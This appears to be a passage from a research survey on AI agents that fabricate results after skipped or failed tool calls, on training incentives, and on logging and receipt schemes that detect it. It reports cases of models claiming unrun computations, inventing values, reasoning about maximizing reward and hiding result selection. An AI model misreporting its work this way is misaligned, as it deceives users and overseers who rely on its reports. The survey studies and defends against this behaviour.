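Normally the model stops after writing an action, and the harness runs the tool before the model answers. A harness can enforce this pause with a stop sequence, a string that ends the model's turn as soon as it appears. This harness had none, so a model could write an action and a final answer in the same turn. If the parser (the code that searches the model's text for instructions) found both, it accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action.

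Suppose the butane agent ran in this harness. The model might request the two MP2 energies and then add, in the same completion, "Gauche butane lies 0.6 kcal/mol above the anti form," a figure it could have learned in training. The harness would deliver the sentence and discard the request, so the reported figure would be about right but would not come from a calculation.

Agents reported results without executing any tool call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, followed by Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B had no such runs. The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's detection rules missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

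The proprietary models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these the model wrote an action and a final answer in one completion. Some of those answers were harmless, such as refusals or unfilled placeholders. The judge counted the answer as fabricated in 272 of the 469 runs.

Gurram also ran Qwen2.5-14B with native function calling, in which the model emits calls in a structured format that the harness can distinguish from prose. The model made tool calls in 93.5% of runs, up from 61% in the text-based harness. False reports were not counted in this comparison, but at most 6.5% of runs with native calling could contain a result reported without any call, compared with at most 39% in the text-based harness.

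The parser rule affected some models more than others. GPT-4.1-nano made a call in 99% of its runs and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 5%. A benchmark that scores only the answers can miss the absence of calls. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when a simple program compared its answers with reference texts, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the calls and the returned values. An answer with an invented temperature for Mumbai can match a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai".

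The behaviour probably isn't caused by the tools being simulated. In a pilot with four OpenAI models, agents gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones, including web search and Python.

Even with native function calling, a model can skip a call it needs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models, many newer than Gurram's, on 750 questions that required a lookup in fields such as finance and medicine. The models skipped the call in 12% to 29% of cases. A skipped call produces a false report only if the answer implies that a lookup took place, and Soni did not count those answers separately.

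### The tool returns nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced the agent to make a call and then returned an output that did not contain the answer. The answers were exact values from fictional company systems, such as the balance of one account, so the model could not know them from training. Retrying returned the same output. Two of the eight failure types had an error status, and the other six had the status "ok". The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 86 questions per failure type.

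| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |
| Output cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value that the output did not support, or if it declined for a false reason, such as a made-up policy. Almost all the dishonest answers gave unsupported values. Some of these repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, but "The current balance is #Zx!!" is much less likely to mislead anyone than an invented balance of $4,182.30. The published rates combine repeated text with invented values, so the figures for garbled and redacted values may overstate how often the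 model made up a number.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer, and ran four models 2,100 times in total.

| Model | Wrong or unsupported value | Failure reported or no result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
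| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The most harmful fault was partial data, where the tool returned a shortened or otherwise degraded result without an error. In those runs, 38.3% of the answers were wrong or unsupported, compared with 6% to 16% for each of the other faults. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the revenue "across all rows", although the correct total was 48,750.

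Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but the 32,000 follows by arithmetic from the tool output, so a search for its source would find one. Only the claim that the number covers all the rows is unsupported.

Truncated output was the least harmful silent failure in the account-balance test and the most harmful in this one, probably because of where the output was cut off. The gap was obvious when the output ended before the requested balance, but half of a sales table can look complete.

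To test whether the content of the output caused the wrong answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failing call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it explicitly denied access. The difference between partial data and denial was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and none) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

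### Do agents invent values after repeated failures?

Repeated failed attempts and a shortage of remaining steps do not seem to explain why agents make up values. When the fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times gave wrong or unsupported values in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once.

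This does not show that retrying prevents false reports. A call that returned partial data appeared to succeed, so those runs fell into the low-retry group and raised its rate of false reports. Repeating the call would also have returned the same partial data. Noticing a problem probably leads agents both to retry and to report it.

Agents also tend not to notice when a tool received the wrong input. Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first call after the model wrote it, for example from London to Manchester. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agent could have seen that the output was for the wrong city and called the tool again, but it rarely did. The same can happen when a chemistry agent opens the wrong molecule's structure file.

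### Do scientific tools fail silently?

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined access to 15 biological databases and other resources through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in a database's programming interface and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects that interface to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. In a typical silent failure, an interface would return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent would describe them as "the records".

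Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally disclosed explicit errors but often failed to mention silent ones. They did not measure this pattern, but it matches the account-balance results. They chose tools whose documentation already suggested problems, so the 91 cases cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are.

Simulations can fail silently too. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a molecular simulation that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. With steps of 10 femtoseconds the program crashes, but with steps of 3 it finishes and returns wrong thermodynamic properties. Only someone who reads the input script can find the mistake.

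However, agents can still misreport a result after an explicit error. In one of the chemistry runs described earlier, the model submitted an energy difference even though the tool had stopped before returning any energies. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, agents in four runs submitted results from a formula or their own code instead of results from the required simulation. Unlike the account-balance test, the chemistry benchmark accepted only a number as an answer.

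### Which instructions and monitors helped?

Sethi and colleagues tested whether agents report failures more honestly when the prompt gives them a way to do so. They added an instruction to begin every answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and listed the conditions that count as failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. They fell only to 6.5% when the prompt told agents to verify the output but did not name a failure status.

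The original instructions also affected the rate, which was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a widely available agent framework, although that run used a simpler test procedure. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to CrewAI's prompt cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas they had held back for testing.

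A missing status line can also serve as a warning. Almost half of the answers without the line were fabricated, while answers that declared a failure were otherwise honest in at least 99.7% of cases. But every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so the test could not measure how often the instruction would make an agent reject a good result.

General instructions to be honest helped less. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to make up a value, wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data, the rate did not fall (38% before, 40% after), presumably because the agents did not notice that anything was missing. Removing the model's written reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%, so the reasoning seems to help agents catch bad data.

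A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also monitored each run. Once an error appeared, the monitor could advise the agent after every step. Before accepting an answer, the monitor's code checked whether the main values occurred in the tool outputs and recalculated sums and averages. The agent could revise a rejected answer once. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong or unsupported ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

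The monitor was much less effective with partial data, where the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs because no error had appeared. Its recalculation could not help either, because a sum of half the rows is still correct for the rows the agent received.

Gurram's simpler monitor reduced wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. It used fixed rules to withhold an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced that share to 37.1%. When Gurram rescored the runs against the correct tool outputs, the monitor's selection of answers to withhold was worse than random, partly because the number rule flagged list numbering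 and parts of dates as unsupported values. The rule also could not catch results reported without any tool call, because there was no output to compare them with.

### The right value is there, but the agent reads another file

Many harnesses save long tool outputs to a file that the agent can open. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects answers, using 158 multiple-choice questions about PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water.

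PHREEQC writes its results to a report. The agent can also request a second file that lists selected quantities with more digits. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the context, shortening it if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the harness supplied a table of contents, and the agent had to open the sections it needed.

In one question, GPT-5.1 had to choose the pH after a first addition of sulphuric acid to pure water. The report listed 2.751, the correct option, and the agent's own file contained 2.75065. When the harness pasted the report, the agent answered 2.751. When the report was in a file, the agent did not open it. It read its own file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and answered 2.750, one of the wrong options.

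PHREEQC always returns the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find the step where each agent went wrong. The table covers the questions with numerical answers.

| Model | How the harness supplied the report | Simulation produced the right value | Agent saw it, if produced | Agent answered with it, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | pasted | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
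| GPT-5.1 | table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | pasted | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | pasted | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about equally often in both conditions, but they gave it as their answer less often when they had to look it up. The GPT models skipped the report in 42% to 60% of the runs with a table of contents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 10%. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy in the same way, but its simulations were right more often, so its overall score did not clearly change.

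The strongest evidence comes from a replay in which Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation, then continued from that point with either the pasted report or the table of contents and allowed no further simulations. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). The loss was about as large for reports short enough to paste in full, so length itself does not seem to be the cause. Length still matters because harnesses put long reports in files, and the agent then has to choose which file to read.

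Telling the agents how to round did not help, but telling them to take the answer from the report brought GPT-5.2 back to roughly its accuracy with pasted reports. With that instruction, all three GPT models gave the right value about 99% of the time when they saw it. Pasting the reports that fit and using a table of contents only for longer ones also removed most of the problem. GPT-5.1 improved with both changes but stayed about five points below its accuracy with pasted reports.

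The benchmark makes some of these errors look worse than they are, because the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. A pH of 2.750 instead of 2.751 would rarely matter in a laboratory. The error was more serious when the agent answered with a different quantity from its own file, such as the logarithm of a substance's activity (its effective concentration). Skipping the report also does not depend on the answer options. When GPT-5.4 had to write the number itself, it left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions.

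A model may open the right output and still report a value it has memorized instead. Soni's tools deliberately returned values that differed from those a model was likely to have memorized. Most models ignored the returned value in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, but two older Llama models did so in 11% and 30%.

### Is the model or the harness the cause?

Both the model and its setup contribute. In Gurram's harness, models reported results without calling a tool in from none to over 40% of runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults about equally often, but Haiku gave more than three times as many wrong or unsupported values. Setup also mattered. Qwen2.5-14B made far more tool calls through a different interface, and GPT-5.2 gave different answers from the same simulation depending on where the report was.

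The evidence about the harness is easier to interpret, because researchers can change one part of the harness and keep the model fixed. Two models differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model, but the support for this is modest. The fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in wrong or unsupported answers and the model explained 3.8%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

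Several fixes follow from the harness's role:

- If the model writes a call and a final answer together, the harness should run the call and reject the answer. A stop sequence is less reliable. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a software bug report in which a model ignored one and made up the tool's response.
- Wrappers should turn silent failures into explicit errors, as Sethi and colleagues propose, although they have not tested this. A wrapper that fetches 1,000 of 10,000 records could pass on both numbers.
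- Answer formats should include a way to report failure, especially where the agent otherwise has to submit a number.
- The harness should paste outputs that fit in the context, and otherwise name the file that contains the authoritative values.

A harness can also keep signed records of its calls, which make the model's claims about tool calls easier to check but do not stop the model from making false ones.

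When the model causes the problem, developers can choose one that reports failures reliably and let it reason before it answers. They can also train it to declare failures, though the outcome depends on whether the rest of its training rewards answers that only look finished. A laboratory could use its own tools to test a scientific agent before relying on it. It could withhold half the rows of a known dataset or stop a simulation early, then check what the agent reports.

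## Does training reward false claims of finished work, and is that deception?

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program, person or other language model grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a false claim that a calculation finished can score as high as a true one, and higher than an admission that the calculation failed.

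### How scoring can favour a false report

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose an energy calculation crashes, and the model has a 20% chance of guessing a value close enough to pass. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting the failure earns none, so training favours the guess.

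Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. The test instructions state a confidence threshold t, such as 75%. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so the same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and admitting failure is better.

False claims about work are harder to penalise, because even a grader with the right answer cannot tell whether the work took place. Suppose a grader gives one point for a report of finished work and 0.3 for an honest report of a failed run. It catches a false claim with probability d, and then gives no point and deducts c. A false claim earns on average

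(1 − d) − d × c

If the grader catches one false claim in ten and deducts nothing, a false claim earns 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.3 for an honest report. The deduction would have to exceed 6 points for honest reports to score higher. A grader that also read the execution log might catch 80% of false claims. False claims would then earn only 0.2 points on average, even without a deduction.

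Halstead and Westover apply this reasoning to deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer. In their example, a user tells the model o3-mini to carry out a computer program by hand, exactly as written, and report the result. A grader that sees the answer but not the reasoning cannot tell whether the model followed every step, so it will tend to prefer an answer that claims it did. They offer this as one possible explanation and suggest experiments to distinguish it from others.

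The argument predicts what a certain kind of grader would reward, but it does not show that any particular false report came from such training. AI companies publish little about the graders they use.

### What reasoning models have claimed

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before answering. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce gave an early warning about these models when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code, in one case on its own laptop. When users challenged these claims, it tended to invent more details to defend them.

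Transluce suggested that rewarding only correct final answers might encourage false claims of finished work. It also identified the setup as a cause, because the software removed o3's earlier reasoning from the context between turns. When a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model no longer had access to that reasoning.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report that accompanied the models, found that o3 made more claims overall than the older o1, and so more accurate claims and more false ones. The difference was minor on a set of 4,000 short factual questions and larger on questions about people. Scoring that does not deduct points for wrong answers would encourage this change, but o1 and o3 differ in too many ways to attribute it to scoring alone. These tests also check facts, so they do not measure how often a model claims to have done work it never did.

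Gurram cites evidence closer to the case of agents, a finding that models with enhanced reasoning invent tools more often. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, in which agents gave more wrong values when they could not write out their reasoning. Both results can be true, because reasoning during a run can help a model notice bad data, while the training that taught it to reason may also have rewarded claims the grader could not check.

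In the 135 machine-written papers, the rate of false claims of completed work among current models ranged from one paper in 15 for GPT-6 Astra to 12 in 15 for Kimi K3. All the agents had received the same integrity rules. The difference may come from training, but it may also come from the harness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the program meant to check whether a run was complete failed to execute much more often for some Claude-based agents.

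### Three explanations for a false report

To deceive ordinarily means to say something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, but researchers can instead use how it answers when nobody gives it a reason to say anything else. The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares this answer with the one the model gives under pressure, to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A model is dishonest in this limited sense if it changes its answer under pressure, but mistaken if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

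A false claim of finished work could be plausible text with no belief behind it, a careless mistake in a long task, or a knowing misstatement. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Evidence | Plausible text | Carelessness | Knowing misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Never considers whether the work ran | Relies on an outdated or mistaken record | Notes the gap before the report denies it |
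| Neutral question about the run | Answers vary between attempts | Same error until the agent rereads the log | Correct answer that contradicts the report |
| Cost-free way to admit failure | Little change | Little change unless it prompts a check | More admissions, if the model was seeking a higher score |
| Direction of errors | Towards what reports usually say | Some make the work look worse | Mostly make the work look better |

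Research reports usually say that the experiments finished and the checks passed, so a model trained on them may write the same even when it isn't true. O3's claim that it ran code on a laptop fits this explanation well. A person who had run the code would probably have used a laptop, and mentioning it did little to make the answer more useful.

The online essay *Why is o1 so deceptive* considers a similar explanation for fake references from o1, an older model, which is that training may have taught it to give plausible answers. Its author found weak support for this in two conversations with o1. The author also thinks that o1 at least skipped an obvious check, and more plausibly meant to deceive, because it could recognise when asked that a user requesting references wanted real ones. But o1 could know this without knowing that a particular reference was fake. A better test would be to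 ask o1, in a fresh conversation, whether that reference exists.

**Carelessness.** *RIDAR* (2026), a paper on detecting integrity problems in research agents, describes an agent that combined several models to classify plant diseases from images. To test whether its choice of models was stable, the agent repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of its predictions (a bootstrap). It chose the model Swin-L in 38 of them (95%), a second model in 25 (62.5%) and a third in 22 (55%).

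The agent later added a fourth model without repeating the test. Its report still called the selection "bootstrap-validated" and stated that the selected core appeared in more than 90% of resamples. Forgetting to update an old claim could explain why the report applied the test to the fourth model, but not the 90% figure, because two of the original three models had already scored far below that.

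Careless reporting is common among human scientists too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, and they describe such errors as mostly inadvertent. Their argument that fabrication is a matter of intent and misattribution a matter of record-keeping is too simple, because an agent can invent a number without recognising that it is invented, and can knowingly present a real number as something it is not.

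InnovationEval provides some of the best evidence that agents can know their own reports are misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, in which agents had to discover a machine-learning technique that improved results as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

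The agents had reported the best of many runs with at most a passing mention of the selection. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the transcripts showed that the agents knew they were doing this, so ignorance cannot explain the missing disclosure. The transcripts are weaker evidence that the agents aimed to mislead, since an agent may know that it selected results without thinking that readers need to know. An agent trying to hide the selection would also probably not mention it, even in passing.

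In the chemistry run, MiMo-V2.6-Flash showed awareness just as clearly when it wrote "I have no energies" and then submitted an energy difference anyway. But the agent could submit only a number, so any honest option had a downside.

In one trace published by OpenAI, from a test involving a falsified survey, the model considered "what to answer to board to maximize final reward". OpenAI notes that the model used words such as "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably. The trace is a good example of the reasoning that the incentive argument predicts, but one case doesn't show how common that reasoning is.

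An agent can be aware of a problem without trying to conceal it. Fei and colleagues found overclaiming in 625 of 800 research runs and omitted limitations in 498. In one of those runs, the agent called its main result "uninterpretable" in its own review but left it in the abstract. An agent trying to hide the flaw would probably not have written that down. A better explanation is that it failed to carry the correction through to the abstract.

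### Can a reasoning trace show what a model knew?

Most evidence that models knowingly misstate their work comes from reasoning traces, and a trace may not describe the process that produced the answer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two papers that give reasons for doubt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often but rarely mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and on some tasks the final answer seldom changed.

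This objection weakens the evidence from an innocent-looking trace more than the evidence from an incriminating one. The first experiment shows that a trace can omit a real influence, so a trace that never mentions a failed run proves little. The sentence "I have no energies" is stronger evidence, because the log confirms it and it was in the context when the model wrote its answer. The model therefore had the information, whether or not that sentence influenced the answer.

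Researchers can test whether such a sentence influences the report by deleting or reversing it in the trace, letting the model continue, and checking whether the report changes. They can also gather evidence without traces. When Sethi and colleagues told agents to begin each answer by declaring whether retrieval had succeeded, dishonest answers almost disappeared, so the agents could evidently recognise most failures. However, the instruction also told them what to look for, and they might not have recognised the failures without it.

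The evidence justifies calling some reports dishonest, namely those in which the agent recorded the truth, could have reported it and stated the opposite. Most logs don't rule out the other two explanations, so not every unsupported claim can be called deception.

### How well does training for honesty work?

OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare serious failures remained. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which could lower the measured rate more than the rate in ordinary use. The results also depend on the reasoning traces being trustworthy.

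Anthropic compared methods for increasing honesty in models that make statements they believe to be false. The most effective were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, however, telling agents never to make up values helped only a little, probably because an instruction to be honest can't correct a mistake the agent is unaware of.

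OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes confession training, which directly rewards a model for admitting misbehaviour. The model first answers, then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The grader scores this confession only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the score for the original answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

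That figure is a share of all cases. If the model misbehaved in half of them, about one misbehaviour in 11 would have gone unconfessed. If it misbehaved in a tenth of them, almost half of the misbehaviours would have gone unconfessed.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the same work on a version of GPT-5, breaks down the results of five tests for made-up facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
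|---|---|---|
| Answer contained made-up facts | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, so any proportions based on them are approximate. The model's confessions flagged about 93% of the answers with made-up facts, but they also wrongly flagged about one in five of the clean answers. In a laboratory, those false alarms would lead people to recheck sound results, which may be acceptable if an unsupported value could ruin an experiment.

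The original answer was still wrong in about 42% of cases. A confession therefore protects readers only if the harness attaches it to the report or blocks the report until someone has checked it. The model must also recognise the problem before it can confess. In the plant-disease run, the agent might have confessed if it had known that its stability test was out of date, but if it had forgotten, it would first have had to compare the report with the log.

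## How can each reported number be tied to the run that produced it?

If the harness records where each number came from while the agent works, the record doesn't depend on the model recognising its own mistakes, as a confession does. For each number, the record needs a log entry for the run that produced it and a link to that entry from the sentence that reports the number. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which proposes publishing research as packages that agents can read, argues that software must create such links during the work, because nobody can fully reconstruct them from a transcript afterwards.

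### What a usable log contains

For the gauche butane calculation described earlier, a log entry might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Entry | What a checker can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Call and inputs | `single_point`, MP2, charge 0, `butane_gauche.xyz` | Which calculation ran |
| Hash of the input file | `9c1f…` | Whether the file has changed since |
| Code and tool versions | script `a81e`, program 4.2 | Whether newer software might explain a different value |
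| Output and its hash | −157.297430 hartree, `07be…` | What the tool returned, and whether the stored copy is intact |
| Start and end time | 14:02:11 to 14:03:40 | Whether the run came before the report |
| Exit status | finished normally | Whether the energy comes from a complete run |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing the file will almost certainly change its hash.

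Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, describe a discrepancy in a notebook that lacked some of these fields. Someone in their materials laboratory had recorded a coating's hardness as 14.1 gigapascals, but the stored measurement file gave 8.97. The notebook had not recorded which version of the reading program produced the value, and 62% of its files had no hash. The notebook alone could not show whether the file had changed, the program had changed or the person had selected a different measurement. Across six studies that people had recorded by hand, 13 of 26 values matched the attached files and four differed. The other nine could not be compared because the reading programs did not extract those quantities.

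The log should include both the call the model wrote and the call that ran, as Gurram's did. Without both records, nobody could have seen that the experiment had changed London to Manchester after the model wrote its request. Complete logs also let researchers repeat the calls. Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls to simulated tools and got the same output every time.

For 12,673 of the 33,583 runs in that study, only the final answer and the number of steps survived, so Gurram could check only the answer. On runs with full logs, the answer-only check accepted 49.4% of answers, compared with 41.5% for the full check, so a missing log can make an agent look more reliable than it is.

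The harness has to write the log because a model can describe a calculation that never ran. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a research assistant that builds its log from actions its software observed. If the only evidence connecting two files is the model's statement, the software labels the link "declared" and never upgrades it. The software also reports its own gaps, such as not hashing files over 512 megabytes, and simulation output can easily exceed that size.

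An agent that can edit files might also edit the log. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An agent that can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the harness should store at least the latest hash where the agent cannot reach it.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent keeps its own records, but it must also supply one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. Reviewers can use this command to check the results without relying on the agent's account, though they can still miss a program that prints a stored answer, like the one in the quantum error-correction task.

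### The chain in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model of provenance, in 2013. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), which extends PROV to AI agents, describes PROV's three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity, so PROV's "agent" is much broader than a language-model agent.

For butane, the chain would be:

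```
butane_gauche.xyz → MP2 run 1   → −157.297430 hartree
butane_anti.xyz   → MP2 run 2   → −157.298412 hartree
both energies     → subtraction → 0.62 kcal/mol
```

An arrow into an activity means the activity used the data, and an arrow out means the activity generated the data. A checker can trace 0.62 back to the two geometry files.

PROV describes where data came from, but it cannot directly express whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that determining this requires comparing the content of the evidence with the content of the claim. If the agent had written 0.26 in its report, the sentence would still derive from the same two energies, so the chain would look the same.

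### Signed receipts for tool calls

A log is useful only if a claim in the report can point to the right entry. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the harness issue a signed receipt for each tool call:

1. The model requests a call, and the harness runs the tool.
2. The harness creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the inputs and output. It adds a few facts from the output, such as the number of results.
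3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The signature is a code calculated from the receipt and the key, so nobody can produce a valid one without the key.
4. The model receives the tool output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it names the receipt behind each claim and marks whether the claim is a direct result or an inference.
5. A separate program looks up the receipts, checks their signatures and compares the claims with the stored facts.
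6. The user sees the answer with labels showing how well the receipts support it.

If the harness is trustworthy and the key stays secret, a valid receipt proves that a specific tool ran on specific inputs and returned a specific output. It doesn't prove that the inputs were right, that the tool worked correctly or that the agent's reasoning was sound. The receipt would still be valid if the agent had opened the pentane file by mistake.

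In the published design, the signature covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the extracted facts. Someone could therefore change a stored fact without invalidating the signature, and only a comparison with the original output would reveal the change.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with inserted errors and 600 clean ones. The system detected 94.2% of references to calls that never ran and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean answers. The 91% figure is doubtful because the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their detection rates, which is 87%. The test also used everyday examples such as emails, and errors in scientific reports may be harder to find.

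The models left out the list of claims and receipts in about 8% to 15% of answers. When this happens, the system treats the whole answer as having no evidence, which is safe but would send many sound answers for checking.

### Linking a claim to its evidence

A genuine receipt can end up attached to the wrong claim. To prevent this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, calculated one hash from the exact claim, its position in the answer, the source passage, the version of the source and the log up to that point. When they swapped parts between records, their checker detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When they moved claims between records, a system that stored citations and logs separately detected 18% of the changes. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the combined hash raised it to 99%.

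These tests cover links that someone changes after the run. If the agent itself cites B's energy as evidence for a claim about C, the combined hash will preserve the wrong link. Hu and colleagues therefore test separately whether the source supports the claim. Their simplest test accepts a claim if at least half its words occur in the source, and it accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. It would also accept "Anti butane lies 0.62 kcal/mol above the gauche form" if the source had "anti" and "gauche" the other way round, because the words are the same. A stricter test still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a set of 384 claim-source pairs.

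Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving each claim its own record. In one of their examples, a draft paper reports 87.4. The software extracts the claim, gives it an identifier and links it to the results of run 7. A checking program finds 84.7 in those results and adds a failed check to the claim's record. If the agent corrects the sentence, the software adds a new record and keeps the old one.

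Each claim in the final draft must have a link to evidence, a record of a failed check, or a label marking it as unsupported. A reviewer could then search for claims that have no evidence or failed a check, instead of reading thousands of log entries. If a laboratory hides private data, the log still shows that a record exists, so reviewers can tell hidden evidence from missing evidence.

This proposal has no test results so far, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues describe the number checker without having built it. Deciding which statements need a record is also difficult in practice. A paper may contain hundreds of claims, and the program that extracts them could miss some.

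### Controlling what enters the calculation

Some systems control the calculations as well as recording them. In El Agente Gráfico, the quantum-chemistry agent by Bai and colleagues, each procedure is a graph of permitted steps, and each step accepts only certain types of input. In one acidity calculation, the agent had optimised a molecule's geometry and needed its free energy. A small language model chose a frequency calculation from the permitted next steps, and the software checked the inputs before running it. When inputs fail this check, the software returns an error so the model can correct them.

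The software can save selected results in a database, each with a permanent identifier that later steps use to retrieve it. In the study of a dye in two solvents, the agent passed the molecule's shapes between programs this way, so it never had to retype their coordinates.

With the same main model, the system scored 90.9% on six exercises, compared with 88.3% for the team's previous agent, and its model costs were about 80% lower. The scores are not strictly comparable because people graded the old agent and a language model graded the new one. They also do not measure how often the final answer misstated a stored result.

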